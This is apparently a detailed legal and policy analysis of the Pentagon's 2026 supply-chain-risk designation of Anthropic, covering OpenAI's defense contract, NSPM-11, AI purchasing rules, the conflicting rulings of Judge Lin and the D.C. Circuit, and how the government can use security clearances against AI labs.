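The March language on surveillance restricts much more, including the purchase of personal data, the practice Amodei had described as legal and dangerous. Its scope is somewhat uncertain because it prohibits only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance and begins with a reference to applicable laws. A government lawyer might argue that analysis that incidentally includes Americans is neither intentional nor deliberate. Even so, the Pentagon appears to have accepted a real restriction on lawful conduct three days after it broke with Anthropic.

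OpenAI also claims that its contract requires its models to stay within current standards even if the government changes them. Lawyers and engineers soon discussed this claim, including Howard and Versweyveld (2026) in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*. The contract's wording only partly supports the claim. The sentence on testing cites a dated version of Directive 3000.09, but the sentence on human control refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. On a plain reading, if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some weapon, OpenAI's prohibition would no longer cover it.

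OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract. Its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software that it operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances take part in the work. OpenAI argues that running only in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because these would need the model on the weapon itself. That seems too confident, since a model in a data centre could choose targets for any weapon with a working connection. But the safety software gives OpenAI a way to detect and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic did not have.

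This technical control may not last. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that military missions depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says it has full discretion over the software that refuses requests, and a refusal arguably prevents a use. If agencies read the instruction that broadly, it would remove the protection that OpenAI considers better than Anthropic's. They could also read it more narrowly, as a rule against shutting a system down.

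OpenAI says it can terminate the agreement if the Pentagon breaks it. To use that right, OpenAI would have to notice the breach and be willing to leave a customer that had just shown what it might do to a departing supplier.

### Did Anthropic's treatment move the others?

The ban cannot fully explain OpenAI's decision, because the company announced its deal within hours of Trump's post and must have negotiated most of it beforehand. The earlier threats could have influenced the decision, since Hegseth made them on 24 February and Amodei publicised them on the 26th. OpenAI instead said that it wanted the military to have strong models and to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs. It also asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

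OpenAI also had a commercial incentive, which it did not list among its reasons. The supplier that had dominated classified work was about to lose that work.

Google and xAI had classified agreements by 1 May, two months after the ban. They probably accepted the "any lawful use" term in some form, since Hegseth had ordered it into every AI contract by July and Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that agreed to it. Their agreements could still contain extra limits, as OpenAI's does. They may have given in after seeing Anthropic punished, or they may have wanted new business, and the timing fits both explanations equally well. If, as Hegseth said, other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, some of them needed no persuading.

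The government's position in court gives the remaining labs more reason to worry. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk in Anthropic if the company had refused the contract term without any public statement. In September the D.C. Circuit also attributed Anthropic's removal to that refusal rather than to its public advocacy, as the National Law Review explained. Under that reasoning, refusing quietly would not have protected the company. Judge Lin had found the opposite a month earlier, which implied that a lab could refuse quietly and lose only the contract. The D.C. Circuit's ruling came too late to influence the agreements of early 2026, but a lab negotiating a renewal now has to take it into account.

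Private customers put pressure on OpenAI in the opposite direction. In the days after its announcement, people uninstalled ChatGPT at a rate nearly 300 per cent higher than before, according to Built In, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the country for a time. OpenAI's stricter surveillance language followed on 2 March. The sequence doesn't prove that lost users caused the change, but it suggests that a lab can lose business by giving the government what it wants.

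### Purchasing rules that reach into the model

Usage clauses govern what the customer does with a model, but the government has also begun to make demands about how models answer questions. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It also called for contracts that make the supplier pay for removing a model if an agency terminates the contract because the supplier failed to comply. That December, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance to agencies on applying the principles.

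Hegseth took up the same theme for the military in his January strategy. He barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases. Such a benchmark could influence a lab's training, because training largely determines how a model answers. People disagree about which answers are neutral, so whoever writes the test gains some say over the model's behaviour. A lab could respond by making a separate version for the government, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, and leave its commercial model unchanged.

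Hegseth also made speed a purchasing criterion. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release. The rule penalises a lab that wants several months of extra testing before giving the military a model, though it doesn't set the model's release date.

The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, has proposed a contract clause for civilian agencies on the government's rights to use AI. The clause could spread the Pentagon's demand far beyond defense, but it binds no supplier until the agency puts it into contracts. The agency can already exclude suppliers faster by removing them from its main purchasing schedule. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* reported that the agency announced on 27 February that it was doing this to Anthropic.

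NSPM-11 now connects these purchasing policies to termination by directing the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, for default or for convenience, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The instruction also covers subcontracts and applies "to the maximum extent permissible by law", as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* noted. An agency that still needs the company can grant a waiver of up to a year.

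Under ordinary termination for convenience, each agency decides whether to keep a supplier. The memorandum replaces some of that discretion with a common rule, so a lab could lose work at several agencies because of its conduct towards one. The memorandum also does not define how many incidents make a pattern. A cautious lab would probably concede more than the text requires, particularly if it depended on a waiver that expired every year.

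The same memorandum also prohibits national security agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and from embedding ideological bias in it. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasted the surveillance ban with the administration's earlier directives, which had avoided such restrictions. But the ban does not address Amodei's objection, which concerned surveillance that the law allows. Small Wars Journal (2026) called the memorandum's accountability language strong but its enforcement weak, with no dedicated body to oversee it. Companies that depart from the policies can lose their contracts, but the memorandum sets no comparable penalty for agencies.

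## The supply-chain-risk designation of Anthropic and the court rulings

The Pentagon used two federal statutes to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The statutes are similarly worded, but a few differences in their definitions strongly influenced which designation survived in court.

### What the two statutes allow

Section 3252 is in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Only the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use it. The head of any executive agency can use FASCSA's version of the power, which is in Title 41.

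Under either statute, the official must find in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official must also tell Congress which less intrusive measures the agency considered and why it rejected them. Neither statute requires a judge's approval beforehand.

The statutes also allow an agency to refuse a contractor permission to hire the excluded supplier as a subcontractor, or to order the contractor to leave that supplier out. For example, if a defense company builds a logistics tool on Claude, the Pentagon can make the company switch to another model even though the Pentagon never bought Claude for that tool.

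| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product | surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise degrade" its function | surveil, deny, disrupt "or otherwise manipulate" its function |
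| Products covered | national security systems and technology bought for them | information technology in general, including cloud services |
| Notice to the supplier | none required before the decision | 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
| Time limits | none | yearly review; the power expires at the end of 2033 |

National security systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. The Pentagon's rules for Section 3252 exclude equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract, so they normally wouldn't cover an engineer's office software. FASCSA, by contrast, covers almost anything that contains a computer.

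The definitions differ even more. Section 3252 covers enemies, whereas FASCSA covers "any person", which can include a loyal American company. It was less clear whether "manipulate" covers a design choice that a supplier makes openly and for honest reasons.

### From the posts to the formal orders

In a post on 27 February, President Trump gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products and told all other agencies to stop using them immediately. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the post in its August judgment.

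A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that order threatened Anthropic's survival. Google had a Pentagon contract and supplied Anthropic with computing power, so it would have had to give up one or the other.

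Neither statute allows such a boycott. The Pentagon can control what goes into contractors' work for it, but it cannot use these powers to choose their other business partners. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for this part of his post and argued that he could not have meant it literally. But he never withdrew it, and at a hearing in March the government's lawyer refused to agree to a court order blocking it.

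Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce the boycott without defending it in court, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already warned clients that contractors might be wise to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump's post within days, although no official had yet made a formal finding about Anthropic. The Office of Personnel Management and the Department of Health and Human Services cut off access to Claude. The State Department told staff in a message to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub[contractor]". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The court found no evidence that the Federal Reserve Board or the Social Security Administration took part.

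The Pentagon prepared its justification afterwards, in a four-page memo that Emil Michael wrote on 2 March. It was the only analysis behind the designation. Michael called Claude a black box controlled by "a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days, by 1 September, and extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

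Under FASCSA, Anthropic would normally have had 30 days to respond before Hegseth decided. He relied on an exception for urgent national security interests, which lets an agency act first and consider the supplier's arguments later. Anthropic did respond, but he did not change his mind. On 4 June, the company told the court about the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

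### Judge Lin's rulings

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. One, in San Francisco, challenged Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation. The other, in the D.C. Circuit, challenged the FASCSA designation. Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction in the San Francisco case on 26 March, blocking all three measures. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, without a trial because she found no genuine dispute about the important facts.

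Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. Judge Lin disagreed because the definition concerns covert acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She cited a 2010 Senate report on the dangers of counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions, which described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups.

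The government also abandoned its most alarming claim. Anthropic gave evidence that a Claude model running on Pentagon systems does not change and that the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered nothing to rebut this and instead argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it, and that the Pentagon no longer trusted the company not to do so.

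Judge Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public. This may understate the security risk. Testing can miss behaviour that a supplier has deliberately hidden, so a buyer has to rely partly on trust, and it may reasonably trust some suppliers more than others. But Section 3252 requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and the government had no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned either.

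In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026), who had also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, criticised the judgment. He argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not make Anthropic likely to commit sabotage.

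She also found that Hegseth had skipped a required step. He stated that less intrusive measures were not available, but neither the government's record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. In her view, the Pentagon could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to stop using Claude.

The government replied that ending its own use of Claude would still leave it inside subcontractors' products. This was one of its better arguments, although Michael's memo did not include it. Judge Lin pointed to a rule that stops contractors from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to companies the government has barred. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may well include the standard version of Claude, so it might not have kept Claude out of those products.

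The finding of retaliation rests on the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. If it showed all three, the government had to prove that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

Judge Lin found direct evidence of the government's motive in officials' statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials also announced the punishment on social media before making the required findings, which suggested to her that they wanted other companies to see it.

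Judge Lin rejected the government's claim that Anthropic would have received the same designation if it had refused silently. She cited a filing in which the government said Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the risk, which undermines the claim that refusing to sign created it. Anthropic had also kept its two restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for classified work.

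Judge Lin ruled that the looser test for a government acting as a buyer did not apply, because telling companies to avoid Anthropic in their private business is regulation. She said the government would have lost under that test too. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

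The last main ground was due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. Judge Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond first, because it had both damaged the company's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work. She relied on *Hesai*, a case the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier about a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A hearing could have made a difference for Anthropic, since it could easily have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about backdoors.

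Anthropic won some of its claims, but Judge Lin rejected its claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and dismissed its claims against agencies that had taken no action.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while the case continued. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges were Karen LeCraft Henderson and two Trump appointees, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao.

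The judges also hinted in their order at how the case might end. In the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation.

Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, in an opinion by Katsas. According to Anthropic's later petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, he read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation by training Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

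The majority's holding that FASCSA does not require hostile intent did not contradict Judge Lin's interpretation of Section 3252. As the National Law Review explained, the majority accepted that she could reasonably find no bad motive and that "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostile intent.

The majority treated several facts as support for the Pentagon's judgement. Anthropic had trained the model and could supply new versions, Claude had refused some government tasks, and the company had questioned the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority also cited the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation.

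Some of this evidence is weak. The refusals Judge Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, not the one built for national security work. Anthropic fixed the problem, and nothing before her suggested that the agency was dissatisfied. Amodei had cleared up the question about the operation before Hegseth issued the designation.

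The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a less intrusive but slow and costly review of Claude's uses system by system. It doubted that the designation harmed Anthropic's reputation more than an ordinary termination on the same security grounds would have. It also noted reports that the company's valuation had passed $900 billion.

It also excused the lack of advance notice because the Pentagon had needed to act fast, since a war against Iran began within days of the dispute. This reason is more persuasive for the ban on new purchases than for the removal of existing systems. If Hegseth had given notice on 3 March, the 30 days would have ended on 2 April, five months before his deadline for removing Claude.

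Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She argued that the general words "or otherwise manipulate" take their meaning from the specific ones before them, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a restriction officials disliked, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

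Henderson's argument seems stronger, though the text gives the majority some support, since "extract data" appears in the same list without any mention of motive. If "manipulate" covers every change to a product's design, as the majority reads it, then it already covers adding an unwanted function for innocent reasons, which makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant.

### Refusal or criticism

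The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The majority saw no link to Anthropic's speech, because the Pentagon had never punished the company during its years of public advocacy on AI safety and kept seeking a deal after Anthropic published articles calling for limits. Judge Lin disagreed because she found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the D.C. Circuit's view, because it concerned only the contract term and there is no sign that he asked Anthropic to stop speaking. A company that had criticised the Pentagon loudly and then signed would probably have escaped the designation.

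The form of the punishment supports Judge Lin's view. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude and might want its contractors to stop using it in their Pentagon work, but not why Hegseth told them to end all business with Anthropic or why Michael counted press coverage as a security risk. Most likely, the refusal triggered the punishment and anger at the publicity made it harsher.

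The courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Judge Lin reviewed the two posts, including their insults and the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit petition concerned a narrower determination under FASCSA. The government could therefore lose the first case and still win the second.

### Would the ruling cover any model that refuses?

A lab could accept the "any lawful use" term but train its model never to explain how to make nerve agents. The model would then refuse a Pentagon team that has a lawful reason to ask because it builds chemical detectors.

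On the majority's reading, this appears to meet every part of FASCSA's definition. The model is information technology, the lab counts as a "person" and controls the model's design through training, and the refusal denies the team a function it wants. The lab's good reason for the training doesn't matter. The major labs all train their models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could find this kind of risk in any of them.

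The same logic extends to ordinary software. The National Law Review pointed out that a cloud company able to cut off nonpaying customers could "deny" the government access, and that a developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" its own program. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asked whether a logistics contractor would be a supply-chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

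To designate a supplier that meets the definition, the agency must also find that the risk is significant, that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. With the nerve-agent model, the Pentagon could ask the lab for a version without that refusal, and a court might expect it to try this milder measure first. But the majority accepted Hegseth's clean break with Anthropic, so these requirements may not restrain a determined secretary much.

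Evidence of distrust would probably matter more. The majority pointed to a failed negotiation, past refusals and doubts about military plans. Officials would have much less to put in the record against a lab that had accepted the Pentagon's terms and fixed problems quietly. The ruling therefore leaves every lab open to designation in principle, but it mainly endangers those that argue with the Pentagon.

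The definition of a supply-chain risk depends little on the contract, as OpenAI's case shows. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, but its safety software gives it more control during an operation than Anthropic ever had. If the ability to change a product creates the risk, OpenAI fits the definition better than Anthropic did. The Pentagon has chosen not to designate OpenAI, but a later secretary could.

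### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also said that Hegseth had bypassed FASCSA's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's own due process decisions, and that the judges had ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

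The complaint about notice has some merit. According to the petition, the majority called the procedural failures harmless because a chance to respond beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. By that reasoning, a secretary who has already made up his mind can skip the procedure without legal consequences.

A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, backed Anthropic, along with former security officials and Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the administration asked the full court to refuse, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most software suppliers, although the government could answer that it has applied this reading to only one company.

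Rehearings en banc are rare, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought this request had a better chance than most because of the dissent, the conflict with the California ruling and the importance of the issue. Morse predicted that the full court would take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favouring the executive. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

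Granting a rehearing would not by itself lift the FASCSA designation, which took effect in March and will remain in force unless a court suspends it or strikes it down, or the Pentagon withdraws it. FASCSA requires the Pentagon to review the designation every year, so the first review should come by March 2027.

### The restrictions in force

Anthropic's FASCSA designation still applies and is not covered by Judge Lin's order, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reported in October. The article described her order on the other designation as a permanent injunction and said there had been no further action in that case. Some news coverage left the impression that Anthropic was free of the ban. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*, for instance, reported that Judge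 Lin's order kept it lifted.

| Government action | Position on 20 November 2026 | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | Judge Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out | Civilian agencies can use Claude but do not have to |
| Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity | Unlawful, and the government does not defend it | Contractors can deal with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work |
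| Section 3252 designation | Unlawful, with a permanent injunction against it | None |
| FASCSA designation | In force | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it |

Under FASCSA, each agency head decides about that agency's own purchases, so the Pentagon's designation does not stop other agencies, such as the Treasury, from buying Claude.

The rules apply to defense contractors through a standard contract clause, FAR 52.204-30, which prohibits them from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". A contractor with this clause may also have to find out where it uses Claude for government work, report that use and remove the model if told to. The Pentagon can add the restriction to an existing contract. Many contractors have received requests to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products.

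An aircraft maker therefore breaks the rule if it uses Claude to write software for a fighter jet, but not if it uses Claude only for its airline customers. The answer is less clear if its personnel department uses Claude to schedule staff for both. The National Law Review expected some contractors to avoid the problem by dropping Anthropic's products altogether. Doing so would meet the demand in Hegseth's post, although the law requires much less.

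## Security clearances and their revocation

In March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude, but it apparently left Anthropic's security clearances alone. The government had consistently provided the clearances the company's staff needed for classified work, and these "remain in place today", according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on 9 March. If officials had suspended them, Anthropic would probably have found that harder to fight in court than the designation.

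### How people and companies get cleared

A personal clearance lets a person see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. A facility clearance is the government's determination that a company may receive classified information, and it covers the organisation as well as its buildings. A lab that itself handles classified material normally needs both.

A lab needs a sponsor to apply for a facility clearance. The sponsor must be a government agency or a cleared contractor that has classified work for the lab to do. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that oversees most cleared companies, then looks into the lab's owners, managers and record.

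The lab also puts forward the employees who need access. Each fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal history. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether to trust the person with secrets. Only US citizens qualify, with rare and limited exceptions. The checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

Because a lab needs a sponsor, officials have some influence over which labs can compete for classified work and how soon. By early March, Pentagon officials said they had cleared xAI and OpenAI for classified systems, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). Associated Press' *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) notes that Trump's six-month phase-out of Claude gave other companies time to get the necessary clearances. The government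 can therefore weaken a lab almost as much by clearing its rivals as by revoking the lab's own clearances.

### A say in who runs and owns the company

A facility clearance also gives the government a say in who runs the company. Under the federal rules for cleared contractors, the company's most senior manager, the chair of its board and the officials responsible for security and insider threats must hold personal clearances at the level of the facility clearance. Other directors don't need one if the company formally excludes them from access to classified information.

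If the government revokes an officer's clearance, the company could lose its eligibility for classified work, according to National Law Review's *Security-Clearance Decisions and Employment Claims in the Space and Defense Sectors*. A lab whose chief executive lost a clearance might therefore have to choose between keeping that executive and keeping its classified contracts.

The rules on foreign ownership, control or influence cover investors. They apply when a foreign person or company can direct a contractor's decisions in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. A cleared company must report, among other things, any foreign holder of at least 5 per cent of a class of its shares, foreign directors, and substantial foreign debts or income.

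If the government finds a problem with a company's foreign ownership, the company has to reduce the risk. For a small foreign shareholder that cannot appoint a director, a board resolution denying it access to classified information is usually enough. If a foreign owner has more control, the government may require outside directors whom it approves. In the strictest arrangements, the foreign owner keeps its financial stake but transfers its voting rights to US citizens with security clearances.

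These rules matter because frontier labs need a lot of capital, and some of it comes from foreign investors. SoftBank, a Japanese company, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. A lab that takes money from a foreign government's investment fund could face similar scrutiny. Cleared companies must also report significant changes in foreign ownership, so a new funding round can give officials a legitimate reason to review a lab's clearance during a dispute. A lab can limit this exposure by putting its classified work in a separate subsidiary and formally excluding the parent company from classified information. But if the parent still trains the models, the subsidiary depends on the parent's staff.

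### What a lab loses at each stage

Officials can act against individual employees or against the whole company, and the damage grows at each stage.

| Action | What follows | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delay or denial of a personal clearance | The employee cannot start classified work | Time, and perhaps a contract it cannot staff |
| Suspension of a personal clearance | Access stops at once while officials investigate | The employee's classified work and briefings |
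| Revocation of a personal clearance | The loss becomes final, normally after written reasons and a chance to respond | A specialist whom only another cleared person can replace |
| Revocation for a manager who must be cleared | The company has to replace the manager in that role | Its facility clearance, if it does not |
| Invalidation of the facility clearance | Existing classified work may continue | New classified contracts |
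| Revocation of the facility clearance | The company returns its classified material | All work that requires access to secrets |

Suspending a clearance can do much of the same damage as revoking it, because a suspension takes effect before any allegation is proved. An employee may win a hearing, but by then the lab may have given their work to someone else or lost the contract.

Some of the losses have little to do with revenue. Cleared employees can receive classified briefings about foreign attempts to steal a lab's models, and without these briefings the lab would defend itself with less information. Clearances also allow some kinds of safety testing. Anthropic says that in 2024 it became the first frontier lab to work with the Department of Energy to evaluate a model in a Top Secret environment. A lab without cleared staff could not take part in such work, and the government would lose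 the lab's expertise.

The most awkward clearances for OpenAI to lose would be those of the engineers it counts among the safeguards in its Pentagon agreement. If officials suspended them, fewer people at OpenAI could see how the military was using its models. The Pentagon could thus weaken OpenAI's limits on use without changing the contract, although it would also lose the engineers' help in running the system.

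### Why courts rarely intervene

The leading case is Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988). The Navy had denied a civilian employee a clearance and removed him from a job that required one. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews some dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could not judge the merits of the clearance decision unless Congress had clearly authorised it to. A clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and the justices thought the executive branch had the expertise to make such predictions.

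Lower courts have applied this rule broadly. National Law Review describes the case of Nathan Mowery, who alleged religious discrimination after he had a psychological evaluation and the CIA stopped processing him for a post. The CIA said it had never formally denied him a clearance. The Fourth Circuit still dismissed his claims in 2022, because the evaluation had assessed his trustworthiness and the judges could not decide the case without second-guessing that assessment. A lab employee who suspected retaliation could face the same obstacle even if officials never called their decision a revocation.

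Despite Egan, courts may be able to hear constitutional challenges to clearance decisions. Later in 1988, in Webster v. Doe, the Supreme Court allowed a man whom the CIA had dismissed to bring constitutional claims, because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. Courts still disagree about how far that reasoning extends from dismissals to clearances.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented a whistleblower in the Ukraine affair during Trump's first term, has so far won his constitutional challenge to the loss of his clearance. Trump revoked it in March 2025, along with those of several other prominent people. Zaid sued in May, and Judge Amir Ali restored his clearance in December. On appeal, his lawyer Abbe Lowell said that Zaid had received no notice, investigation or interview, according to Law&Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*. Lowell argued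 that Trump had decided the outcome first and told the agencies to carry it out, so no official had made the individual security judgement that Egan protects.

Four law firms have also won in the lower courts. In 2025 Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at firms whose lawyers had opposed him or worked with prosecutors who investigated him. His orders cited, among other reasons, Perkins Coie's work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and Andrew Weissmann's return to Jenner & Block after serving as a prosecutor on the Mueller investigation. He also told agencies to end the firms' federal contracts and bar their employees from federal buildings. District judges ruled that the White House could not enforce the orders against Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, according to Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against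 them* (2026).

The Justice Department was ready to drop its appeals in the law firm cases in March 2026 but changed course. A D.C. Circuit panel heard those appeals and the one in Zaid's case on 14 May. Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what would happen if a Democratic president revoked the clearance of every lawyer who represented a Republican. Abhishek Kambli, for the government, agreed that no court could review such a revocation and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. On that view, no court could review a president's decision to suspend every clearance at a lab because its chief executive had called for stricter AI regulation.

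The panel had apparently not ruled by 19 November. *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026) reports that on that day Paul Clement, who represents the firms, said the case could go on to the Supreme Court, especially if the panel is divided. A division is plausible because Neomi Rao, who voted to uphold Anthropic's designation, sits with two judges appointed by Barack Obama.

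Even a complete victory for Zaid and the firms might give labs limited protection. Trump stated his reasons in public orders aimed at named people and firms, so the judges did not have to guess his motive. An official who quietly suspended three engineers' clearances over their foreign contacts would leave much less evidence, and a court would have to examine the security judgement itself to find out whether it was a pretext.

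Lab employees may find it easier to hold the government to its procedures than to challenge its motives. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that intelligence agencies had to follow their own termination rules before firing officers who had worked on diversity programmes, even though the order came from the top (Law&Crime, *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). The case was not about clearances, but if courts extended its reasoning to them, lab employees could at least insist on the written reasons and hearing that the government's rules normally provide.

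### How the targets responded

SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, is the closest precedent for a lab because it sells software and had offended Trump only by employing someone he disliked. Chris Krebs, its chief intelligence and public policy officer, had led CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, during Trump's first term and rejected his claims about the 2020 election. On 9 April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revoke Krebs's clearance. He also suspended the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne, until officials had reviewed whether they were in the national interest, SC Media UK reported.

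SentinelOne had little to lose directly. It said in *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* that fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, that it would cooperate with the review and that it expected no material effect on its business. It also called the White House "a crucial collaborator". Krebs resigned the following week. According to SecurityWeek, he told staff that the decision was his alone and said, "This is my fight, not the company's."

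If Krebs was telling the whole story, the company never had to give in, because he chose to leave. Still, an order that affected fewer than ten of its employees' clearances led to the company losing a senior executive within about a week. CTech's *Trump targets SentinelOne over ex-cyber chief, and the industry goes silent* observed that most of the industry kept quiet. Other security companies also sell to the government and had reason to fear that defending SentinelOne would make them the next target.

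Four law firms sued. Other major firms settled before Trump issued orders against them, together promising hundreds of millions of dollars in free legal work for causes the administration supported. These settlements are weak evidence of how much leverage clearances alone give the government, because Trump's orders also threatened federal contracts and access to federal buildings. A firm whose lawyers cannot enter federal buildings may be unable to represent some clients, so it could lose far more business than its cleared lawyers bring in.

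The law firms that fought have so far done better than the government's threats implied. Anthropic hired one of them, WilmerHale, for its California lawsuit and cited the rulings for two others, Perkins Coie and Jenner & Block, in its complaint, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Taps Trump-Targeted Law Firm to Fight Blacklisting* reported. It used the rulings to support its free speech and due process claims, although no one had acted against its own clearances.

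### Which labs are exposed

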